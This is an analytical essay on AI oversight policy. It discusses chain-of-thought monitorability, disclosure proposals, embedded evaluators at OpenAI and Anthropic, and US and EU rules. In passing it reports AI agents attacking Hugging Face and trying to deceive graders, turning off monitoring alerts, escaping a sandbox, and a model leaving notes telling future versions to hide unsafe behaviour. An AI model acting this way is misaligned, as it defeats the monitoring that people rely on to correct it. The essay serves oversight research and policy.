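A developer that sets its own conditions can also change them. In its 2025 framework, quoted by AiNews, OpenAI says it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework requires rigorous checks first, but OpenAI's safety standard still depends on how its least careful competitor behaves.

Some changes to thresholds are legitimate. Feakins and colleagues describe safety cases as dynamic documents and oppose turning them into rigid standards, because engineers keep learning about a system throughout its life. If a threshold could never be revised, a developer might have to keep a useless test or ignore a better one. It would be reasonable to let developers change a threshold if they publish the old and new thresholds, and the evidence for the change, before the affected model reaches either one. A change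 made after the model has failed deserves much more suspicion.

The three dismissed researchers propose a simpler condition, which is that developers should not do anything that further reduces monitorability while they rely on it for safety. OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor as it scales them up, so it would probably have to stop scaling until someone solves the problem or builds a safety case that doesn't depend on reading the model's reasoning. An advantage of this condition is that a company can't meet it by writing a more persuasive document. But monitorability scores vary between tests and lengths of reasoning, so the company would still have to say which declines count.

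OpenAI has since suggested that companies adopt common thresholds. Around the start of December, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers prove their safeguards are adequate before a model passes an agreed level of capability. For the first level, the proof would concern monitorability. Shared rules would remove the main excuse for lowering standards, because careful companies would no longer lose ground to their rivals. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

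OpenAI would base the levels on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and on other tests. Jakub Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more dangerous through reinforcement learning without reaching the threshold. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them, so for now other companies would have to rely on OpenAI to report when a model had reached the threshold.

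## Public reporting and independent evaluation

Outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for its perplexity figures, and nearly everything else the public knows about how well monitors work on the newest models also comes from the models' developers. Developers can publish more of their measurements and let outsiders check them. Neither step helps much without the other, because readers have little reason to rely on unchecked results, and evaluators who can't publish their findings inform only the company.

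### Five things to publish

Davies and Bearman want developers to make five disclosures, one for each condition that chain-of-thought monitoring depends on:

- Outside access: qualified outsiders get the model's raw reasoning, without summaries, and the relevant details of its architecture, on clearly stated terms.
- Legibility: the average score on the scale from 0 to 4, for each type of task.
- Faithfulness: the results of hint tests, paraphrase tests and tests that alter the reasoning, from before and after post-training.
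- Detection: the share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitors, with an account of how the monitoring in the test differs from the monitoring in daily use.
- Uplift: how well a monitor does with the actions alone, the reasoning alone and both together, for each kind of threat as well as on average.

Access comes first because outsiders need the raw text to repeat the other four measurements. With access, evaluators would also notice at once if a new model stopped writing its reasoning down. Davies and Bearman suggest that developers report every quarter or with each new model. Developers already publish system cards, so the extra work is fairly small, and the disclosures don't restrict what they build.

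Davies and Bearman leave aside whether a developer's monitors cover all the relevant activity, which is a serious gap. In July 2026, OpenAI could have published an excellent detection score even though the agents attacking Hugging Face were running without misalignment monitors. A developer should therefore also publish the share of its agents' activity that its monitors cover.

### How they chose

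Davies and Bearman chose the five disclosures from 21 candidates, which they drew from research papers, developers' reports and other sources. They scored each candidate from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria: how informative it is, whether a tested method for measuring it exists, whether outsiders can verify it, how easily a developer can collect it, and how likely companies are to publish it. They then picked the best candidates for each condition instead of the highest totals overall, because a set that ignored one condition could miss the point at which monitoring fails.

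| Condition | Chosen | Total | Best candidate left out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes out its reasoning and needs to | Access to raw reasoning | 22 | Share of reasoning done internally | 16 |
| | Architecture details | 17 | | |
| A person can read it | Legibility | 18 | Length and coverage of the reasoning | 18 |
| It reflects the computation | Paraphrase tests | 20 | Change in faithfulness during post-training | 18 |
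| | Hint tests | 19 | | |
| | Tests that alter the reasoning | 19 | | |
| The monitor catches harm | Share of harmful behaviour missed | 19 | Real incidents that got past monitors | 18 |
| Reading adds to watching | Uplift | 16 | Computing power per token of reasoning | 16 |

They broke the two ties in favour of the more direct measure. The totals are rough because the scale defines only its end points, not what separates a 3 from a 4. About ten outside researchers commented on the top candidates but did not score the list independently. The choices are still fairly robust, because counting informativeness twice would break both ties in favour of the chosen candidates and wouldn't put any rejected candidate ahead.

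The method favours what is easy to see from outside. Pressure on the reasoning during training got the top mark for informativeness, and Davies and Bearman call it the best-documented cause of hidden reasoning. Its total score was still only 12, because companies guard their training methods and outsiders can't verify claims about them. A developer that had accidentally graded its model's reasoning, as both Anthropic and OpenAI did, could therefore make all five disclosures without mentioning it.

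Reports of real incidents that monitors missed scored one point too low to be selected. Davies and Bearman consider these reports the most direct evidence of failure and cite aviation and nuclear power as precedents, but they expect developers to resist publishing them. That resistance seems a poor reason to leave them out. Incident reports would be a good sixth disclosure because a detection score covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that testers thought of, and the Hugging Face attack was dangerous partly because nobody had thought of it.

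### What the companies publish now

Davies and Bearman compared their list with what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. They rated all three companies' reporting as full on uplift and partial on everything else. OpenAI was the first developer to include uplift in a system card, for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026.

Companies with identical marks still differ in some ways. Anthropic and OpenAI include faithfulness tests in their system cards, whereas Google DeepMind mostly covers faithfulness in separate research papers. Some of the record on access describes what companies intend to do. Google DeepMind says it may share raw reasoning when this is proportionate to a specific safety question. Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to tell outside evaluators about a model's architecture if that is "highly relevant" to assessing a risk.

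Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all five items is feasible, since at least one company has reported on each. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because four of the five have been reported only in part. No company has yet shown that it can report any of those four in full, let alone that it is willing to.

Even when companies score full marks for uplift, readers can't compare their results, because the companies use different tasks, conditions and measures. If one company reported an uplift of 0.27 on sabotaged code and another reported 0.09 on health questions, a reader couldn't tell whose model's reasoning was more useful to a monitor. Davies and Bearman want embedded evaluators or an independent verification organisation to repeat their audit with deeper access.

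### Reasons to keep quiet

Published raw reasoning could expose harmful material, and competitors could train their own models on it. The proposal therefore limits access to vetted outsiders such as governments, accredited researchers and embedded evaluators. An evaluator who reads a few thousand transcripts on a company computer would find it hard to take away enough text to train a rival model.

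A model's architecture is harder to keep secret because one sentence can reveal the idea. Anthropic warns that such information "presents a high risk of inadvertent leaks", and vetting does little to prevent careless remarks. Redwood Research suggests reporting a model's depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, which would reduce this risk.

Companies could also game the measures. Davies and Bearman don't name the tests a developer has to use, so that it can adopt better ones and can't just train its models to pass a known test. They add that a company that improved one score while neglecting the others would produce visibly inconsistent results. But a developer could still pick tests that flatter its models. Suppose a model scores 3.6 for legibility, and its successor scores 3.1 on the same test but 3.7 on a new one. If the company publishes only the 3.7, a clear decline looks like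 a small improvement. A simple remedy would be to require developers to report results from both tests whenever they switch.

GPT-6 Astra is the most difficult case for disclosure. OpenAI reported that the model was much harder to monitor, US senator Chris Van Hollen pressed Sam Altman about it, and OpenAI released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman accept that reputational pressure may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

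Voluntary disclosure can also put the company that tests most at a disadvantage. OpenAI's detailed tests gave its critics their best material, and a competitor that had run fewer tests would have had less to admit. Holding all companies to the same reporting duty would remove the advantage of testing less. Still, outsiders could not have had an informed argument about Astra without OpenAI's figures, and Davies and Bearman's modest claim that disclosure lets others respond seems right.

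### Working inside the company

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an external interface before release. Companies have supplemented this with other checks. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, for example, also describes reviews of the company's methods and trials by subject experts. But a tester who sees only the model learns little about how the company uses it. Someone could have tested GPT-5.6 Sol for months without discovering that OpenAI's agents were leaving each other notes on an internal server, or that nobody had switched on the monitors.

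GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock et al., September 2026) argues that evaluators working inside an AI company can make deeper and more flexible assessments under stronger security controls. It recommends that developers start with assessments of how internal agents are monitored, the security controls and permissions that limit those agents, and the alignment of the models. It also calls for the assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate disputes.

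The main precedent is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each company gave METR its most capable internal models, their raw reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. Anthropic also let a tester work inside the company for three weeks. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, the tester imagined he was an evil Claude and tried to work out how to start a "rogue AI deployment" without getting caught.

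METR assessed whole companies instead of single models and designed the exercise to repeat at intervals, independently of product launches. This design is sensible because the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release. The weakness is that METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public facts could appear in the public version.

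OpenAI tried giving outside evaluators closer access from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises. The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive details, and the researchers had no right to disclose those redactions on their own.

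The separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack involved two people from METR and one from another nonprofit. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they warned that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". With more time, people could have checked more of the agents' work, which is an argument for longer stays as well as wider access.

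### A promise and two sets of terms

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to host independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On 12 September, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

In October, Anthropic announced the terms of its arrangements with METR and the consulting firm Accenture. METR's staff get "employee-like access" to hardware, office space and internal tools and systems, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a *Wall Street Journal* report. Anthropic tells its employees to share information with METR, except for certain categories, including model architectures. This exception excludes the information an evaluator would need to judge whether a model still has to write its reasoning down, though METR may still get some of it because Anthropic said it would generally seek to share highly relevant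 details.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table summarises what OpenAI and the assessors have announced about them.

| Assessor | Subject | Duration | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their safeguards | Four months, six people | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data and rewards, monitoring systems, approved staff |
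| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A first phase on that one run | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs through models' internals | No end date announced | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

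OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their project with about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, but have not yet settled its scope.

Transluce states its financial terms most clearly. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that neither the nonprofit nor its staff will accept payment from OpenAI, which will supply only computing power, devices and workspace. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Funding on that scale lets an evaluator refuse bad terms, provided the money doesn't come from the developers it assesses.

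The announced agreements fall well short of what Altman promised, and Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack. Employees' conversations matter because they show which worries people raised and what happened next. In the Hugging Face case, an evaluator might have learned more about why staff let the test continue from such messages than from any test of a model.

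The larger difference is that Anthropic's employees may share anything outside the listed exceptions, whereas OpenAI's assessors see only what OpenAI has agreed to show them. Anthropic's rule is much better for finding unexpected problems, because evaluators can't negotiate in advance for access to files they don't know exist.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI gives the assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi welcomes the agreements as a first step with credible partners but points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. None of the projects focuses mainly on security controls and permissions,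 one of GovAI's three areas.

Six weeks can be enough to review a set of tests, and a short pilot can reveal practical problems before anyone commits to a multi-year assessment. But GovAI's case for continuous assessment is strong because the industry changes quickly. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, changed almost completely between July and October, so an assessment that ended in August would now be out of date.

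### Testing four claims

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment and controls or those of their successors. Apollo will assess OpenAI's four claims about training, testing, internal use and detectability. Its evaluators can more easily find evidence against each claim than prove it.

To check whether training encouraged subversion, Apollo can examine recorded attempts from reinforcement learning, along with the available reasoning and rewards, and question versions of the model saved at different stages. Suppose it finds 50 attempts in which the model tampered with a safety check. If those attempts received an average reward of 0.9, while honest attempts at the same tasks received 0.6, training favoured tampering, even if OpenAI did not intend it to. Apollo could then give the same tasks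 to an early and a late version of the model to see whether tampering had become more common.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports an earlier OpenAI finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. This behaviour is a good place for the Apollo researchers to start looking.

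The claim about testing is that strong evaluations do not bring out subversion. One clear case of subversion would refute it, but repeated failure to find one may only mean that the testers lacked imagination or that the model recognised the test. Apollo should be well prepared for this difficulty, because its earlier work with OpenAI found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave.

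OpenAI claims that models have not attempted subversion in internal use. That already looks doubtful because its agents have turned off monitoring alerts, though perhaps not always to hide something. Apollo therefore needs to define what counts as an attempt before it looks at the records. Otherwise, OpenAI could argue that each case did not count.

Even a clean record would mean little unless monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion. If OpenAI's monitors had an independent 70% chance of catching each attempt, the chance that they would miss three out of three would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. If models' shorter reasoning reduced the detection rate to 20%, that chance would rise to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, and a clean record would be nearly worthless as evidence. Apollo plans to publish its findings on internal use and detectability in the same report, which should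 make it harder to quote a clean record without the detection rate.

### What evaluators may publish

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions and which questions it couldn't assess. This is a clear improvement on the summer pilot, in which evaluators could not disclose redactions on their own.

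Transluce has editorial control over its report, and OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will also publish a list of the access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it. Every agreement should give the evaluator the right to publish such a list. Readers can learn from a refusal even if the material stays secret, and a company that knows its refusals will be published has a reason to refuse less often.

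Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. This further restriction is harder to defend, because an internal research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and the public might never learn of a similar danger that Transluce had found. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions. That gives a body above the company's executives a chance to act, but leaves other developers and governments uninformed. A better rule would delay publication until OpenAI had fixed the problem.

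Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in November and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo has to find the gap in the logs before it can publish this. If the logs are outside its agreed access, it can publish only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits its conclusions.

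There is a fair reason for the rule, since engineers can be wrong and a rumour in an official report could do real harm. But it lets the company veto some facts that only its staff know. It would help to require OpenAI to confirm or deny a statement within, say, two weeks, and to give a reason if it does neither.

### Three dismissals

Employees also need to know that they can speak safely. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all co-written the 2025 position paper on chain-of-thought monitoring. The researchers and OpenAI disagree about the reason.

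OpenAI had opened an investigation into the leak behind The Information's report on Astra's design. It suspected the three employees of giving information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Some of their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, were set to disappear. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and the company fired them a week later.

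Balesni says the investigators identified the outsider as Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. METR had hired him to help with the Hugging Face investigation, and OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR on it, so the two had an official reason to talk.

OpenAI maintains that it dismissed all three for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

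The researchers say they never received a written explanation, and Understanding AI reports that each heard a different reason. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, even though, in his words, "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked secrets. He denies this and says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared with him.

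Wang's case is different. She says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting and then failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. The reason she was given was that she had accessed the email, but OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. If so, it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

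Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its designs, and it may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more. The researchers have an obvious interest in defending their own version. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use the disappearing messages to prove whether secrets left the company.

Whatever the truth, the dismissals arose from work that embedded assessment requires. In their open letter, the three researchers write that they acted "within the working norms of the time" and talked to outsiders in coordination with board members and top executives. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also urged OpenAI not to use their firing as a pretext for ending its partnerships with outside auditors. OpenAI has kept its partnerships but tightly controls the conversations.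 It chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

An engineer with a complaint about her own manager is unlikely to raise it on those terms. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how employees may deal with auditors. Anthropic's list of exceptions is a reasonable model, because an employee can check it before speaking. A company could also approve a channel that records these conversations, with managers able to open the records only after a formal complaint. Employees would then not need Signal, and the records would provide evidence in a dispute.

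### Paid in access

In September, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and organisation leaders signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what makes an embedded evaluator credible. The letter says that no frontier AI company should own or govern an evaluator, or have other significant business with one. Evaluators should control what they write, disclose their conflicts of interest and accept no reward that depends on their findings. The letter also calls for each company to host several evaluators and let them report where they disagree.

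Goodfire fits these conditions worst. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and will help them debug training runs, which thezvi compares to contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but "technical help" is a more accurate name for it than "independent assessment". The condition on other business also deserves attention at Anthropic, since a consulting firm like Accenture earns its money by selling services to large companies.

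Apollo has a subtler conflict of interest. It has worked with OpenAI to test the company's anti-scheming training, and will now judge whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to subvert their safeguards. That experience also makes Apollo well qualified. Few people have this kind of expertise, so disclosing the conflict and getting a second opinion is more realistic than searching for experts with no past connection to OpenAI.

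Strong opinions can compromise an evaluator's impartiality as much as money can. Greenblatt had publicly criticised Astra's reported design and drafted a proposal to restrict such designs, and METR has since hired him. OpenAI could reasonably worry about his impartiality, just as the public could worry about an evaluator that hoped OpenAI would buy it. Hosting several evaluators with different views addresses this problem better than letting the company exclude its critics.

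OpenAI has some power to exclude people, because it must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones objects to this power and to OpenAI's control over which staff the assessors can meet. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' announcements confirm many of the terms the magazine criticises. Some screening is necessary, because companies fear that evaluators will take secrets to their rivals. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among the company's protocols. Publishing the grounds for rejection, and the number of people rejected on each, would make the screening harder to abuse.

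An evaluator that refuses payment still isn't fully independent, because access to the developer's systems is valuable too. Transluce hopes to do a larger assessment in early 2027, but has not finalised the details with OpenAI. Its reputation as an embedded evaluator depends partly on getting that work, which a harsh first report could put at risk. Nothing suggests that Transluce will soften its findings, but readers shouldn't have to rely on its character. An evaluator would have much less to lose by publishing bad news if the developer agreed to several years of access before the first report, and could end the agreement only for a security breach confirmed by someone outside the company.

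## Laws and government agreements

Evaluators who work inside a company by invitation can lose their access whenever the company withdraws the invitation. A law can guarantee that access and place the same duties on every competitor. By late 2026, the European Union and some American states had rules for the most capable AI models, while the US federal government relied mainly on a voluntary accord. Most of these rules deal with catastrophic risk in general and have little to do with a model's reasoning.

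| Instrument | Monitoring | Models that undermine oversight | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developers keep assessing risks after release | Developers must assess the risk of losing control of a model | Outside evaluators get chains of thought, where these exist |
| California's SB 53 | Developers publish how they manage risk, including in internal use | Developers must report some acts of deception | No requirement |
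| New York's RAISE Act | Developers publish a similar framework | Developers report safety incidents within 72 hours | No requirement |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Companies monitor models' capabilities and alignment | Controls should keep models from hacking in unintended ways | No requirement |

### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ elementary operations. A company that offers such a model in the EU has to evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

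A Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out how companies can comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply, while others must show it in another way. The code's safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control includes deception by a model and evasion of human oversight.

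The Code goes further on reasoning than the American rules do. After release, a signatory must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, a version with the fewest safeguards, and both versions' chains of thought if available. Models that are about as safe as one the signatory has already assessed are exempt from this requirement. The Code's examples of safeguards a signatory may choose include making chain-of-thought reasoning more transparent and removing training data that could teach a model to write unfaithful reasoning.

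The access rule is valuable, since Davies and Bearman put outside access to raw reasoning first among their five disclosures. But the words "if available" create a large loophole. A developer could replace the chain of thought with latent reasoning and hand over nothing without breaking the rule. The Code does not require developers to keep reasoning readable or to explain why it has become less so.

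Most of the duties also apply only if the company places a model on the European market. The Code covers risks that arise while such a model is being developed, but it is doubtful how far European rules apply to a model that a company never means to release, like the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### What California counts as deception

SB 53, signed in California in September 2025, was the first state law specifically on frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a transparency report for each new frontier model. This report can be part of a system card, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI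 With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists four kinds. The first three are theft or alteration of a model's weights that causes death or injury, a catastrophic risk that materialises, and loss of control of a model that then kills or injures someone. The fourth, which does not require anyone to be harmed, is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

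This last definition covers deception only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to bring it out and, as Goodwin notes of the final law, demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The limits exclude much of what has worried researchers in 2026. A model that hides a fudged test from its monitor has deceived its developer, but on an ordinary software project the deception does not threaten 50 lives. Astra wrote its paragraph about a desk and a mug during a test, while following instructions. The agent that disabled security alerts because it misunderstood a request about Slack probably wasn't deceiving anyone.

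The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. It happened during an evaluation designed to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception may not apply. The agents did try to deceive the graders. The company is the first to judge whether this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The definition also depends on what the developer can see. If a new model writes down less of its reasoning, its developer may have fewer incidents to report even if the model deceives it just as often, and a regulator could easily take the drop as an improvement. The law would work better if developers also had to report how well their monitors detect deception.

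SB 53 can indirectly require monitoring because a developer must follow the framework it publishes. A company that promises to monitor all its internal agents but doesn't can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though the publicity would probably hurt it more. A $1 million penalty is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year, which could be fined as much as $600 million under the European rules.

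This arrangement can also reward vague promises. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with ten principles of AI governance, finds only partial or vague alignment, and calls the regime "foundational but limited". Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes it more favourably, as structured transparency that builds the evidence for later regulation. Both views are reasonable, but the reports will provide poor evidence if they omit the most useful measurements.

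Employees can fill some of the gaps. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* says that SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents when they report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. The protection covers reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company. It probably wouldn't cover a conversation with an outside evaluator, and at least two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed say such a conversation got them into trouble.

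### Audits in New York, Illinois and California

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A first report after three days will often be wrong or incomplete. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI needed more than a month to publish a full account. But an early warning is most useful to other companies that the same agents might attack, and the developer can correct the details later.

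Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. Audits could correct the main weakness of the disclosure laws, which is that a company can describe its monitoring accurately and still run it badly. However, an annual audit of individual models would mostly describe products that customers had stopped using. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, before the end of that year. Auditors should therefore concentrate on the company's monitoring, permissions and procedures, which last longer.

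Someone also has to decide who is fit to audit. SB 813, introduced in California in 2025, proposed that the state's attorney general license private organisations to set standards and certify developers that met them. The original bill would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. That protection would attract companies to the scheme, but they might look for the most lenient certifier, and a court might then excuse a developer because a weak inspection found nothing wrong.

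AB 1405, from the same year, proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing audits that state law requires, and letting people report auditors' misconduct. A public register is a modest measure, but it would be useful in a field where evaluators may have worked for the company they assess, or hope to. Neither proposal defines what a competent audit of a model's reasoning would involve, which is harder than registering auditors.

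### How OpenAI applies the rules

A company has to turn these duties into procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), serves as both the framework that California requires and the public summary that the European Code requires. The company's older Preparedness Framework still covers internal practices that go beyond the law.

For loss of control, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers:

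- A Tier 1 model can complete complex tasks but falls short of expert humans, and it deceives only in narrow situations that prompt it to.
- A Tier 2 model is about as good as an expert at long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by a monitor that reads its chain of thought.
- A Tier 3 model beats the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

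OpenAI has named evasion of chain-of-thought monitoring as a dangerous capability in a document it wrote to satisfy the law, although the laws don't require this. But the document calls its tiers for this capability exploratory, except for risks of self-improvement, and doesn't say which safeguards each tier requires. The tiers also measure only a model's ability to evade a monitor, so a model may stay in the same tier if its reasoning becomes short and uninformative for some other reason, even though oversight suffers just as much.

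Before release, OpenAI compares a model's test results with its thresholds and considers how well the safeguards reduce the remaining risk. It doesn't release the model if that risk is too high. If it accepts the risk, it documents why, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This document is close to a short safety case. For a model like Astra, one such condition might be that the model can complete a dangerous task without writing out its reasoning. Publishing the conditions would let outsiders notice when one had been met.

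SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI's commitment on internal use is weaker. Its framework applies to models it has released "and in some cases internally with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms", but doesn't specify the cases.

A company can describe a safeguard correctly and still not know that it has failed. OpenAI published the framework about two days after an internal team noticed the agents' message board. The framework lists sandboxes with restricted outward connections among the company's security measures, but agents got out of one six weeks after it was published.

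OpenAI has a plan for responding to incidents. Staff may learn of a problem from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. They assess how serious it is, contain it and look for the cause, and the company then works out whether any law requires a report. This order is sensible for a known incident, but the plan couldn't help with the message board because the leaders responsible didn't recognise it as an incident.

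The framework also shows that making companies' promises enforceable gives them a reason to word those promises loosely. OpenAI writes that it "may" obtain input from external experts and that risk assessment "may" take place throughout a model's life. In an August statement, reproduced in *OpenAI tightens controls* from Representative Lieu's office, OpenAI said it had introduced "universal monitoring for risky actions and misalignment" across all uses of Astra as an agent. That is a much clearer commitment than anything on monitoring in the framework. Regulators could ask companies to put such public commitments into their frameworks. Dropping one would then require an explanation, because SB 53 already requires developers to publish material changes to their frameworks within 30 days and justify them.

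### A voluntary accord with deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to run internal controls on its models, assign a team to check that those controls work, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

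Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The companies are to meet and work out standards themselves. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

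On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force and the companies set dates, which CNA reports from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that monitor alignment and keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
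| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates improve on a one-page promise, because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named its auditor. But the companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and an auditor would normally want to know the standards before accepting the job. The commitment on the board meeting is also only an aim.

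Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended, but the company decides what those controls are meant to do. If a company chooses to monitor only its agents' actions, an auditor could confirm that the monitor works as intended without mentioning that the agents' reasoning has become unreadable. The minimum standards could prevent this by requiring companies to report monitoring uplift, or at least to explain which evidence their monitors use and what that evidence is likely to miss.

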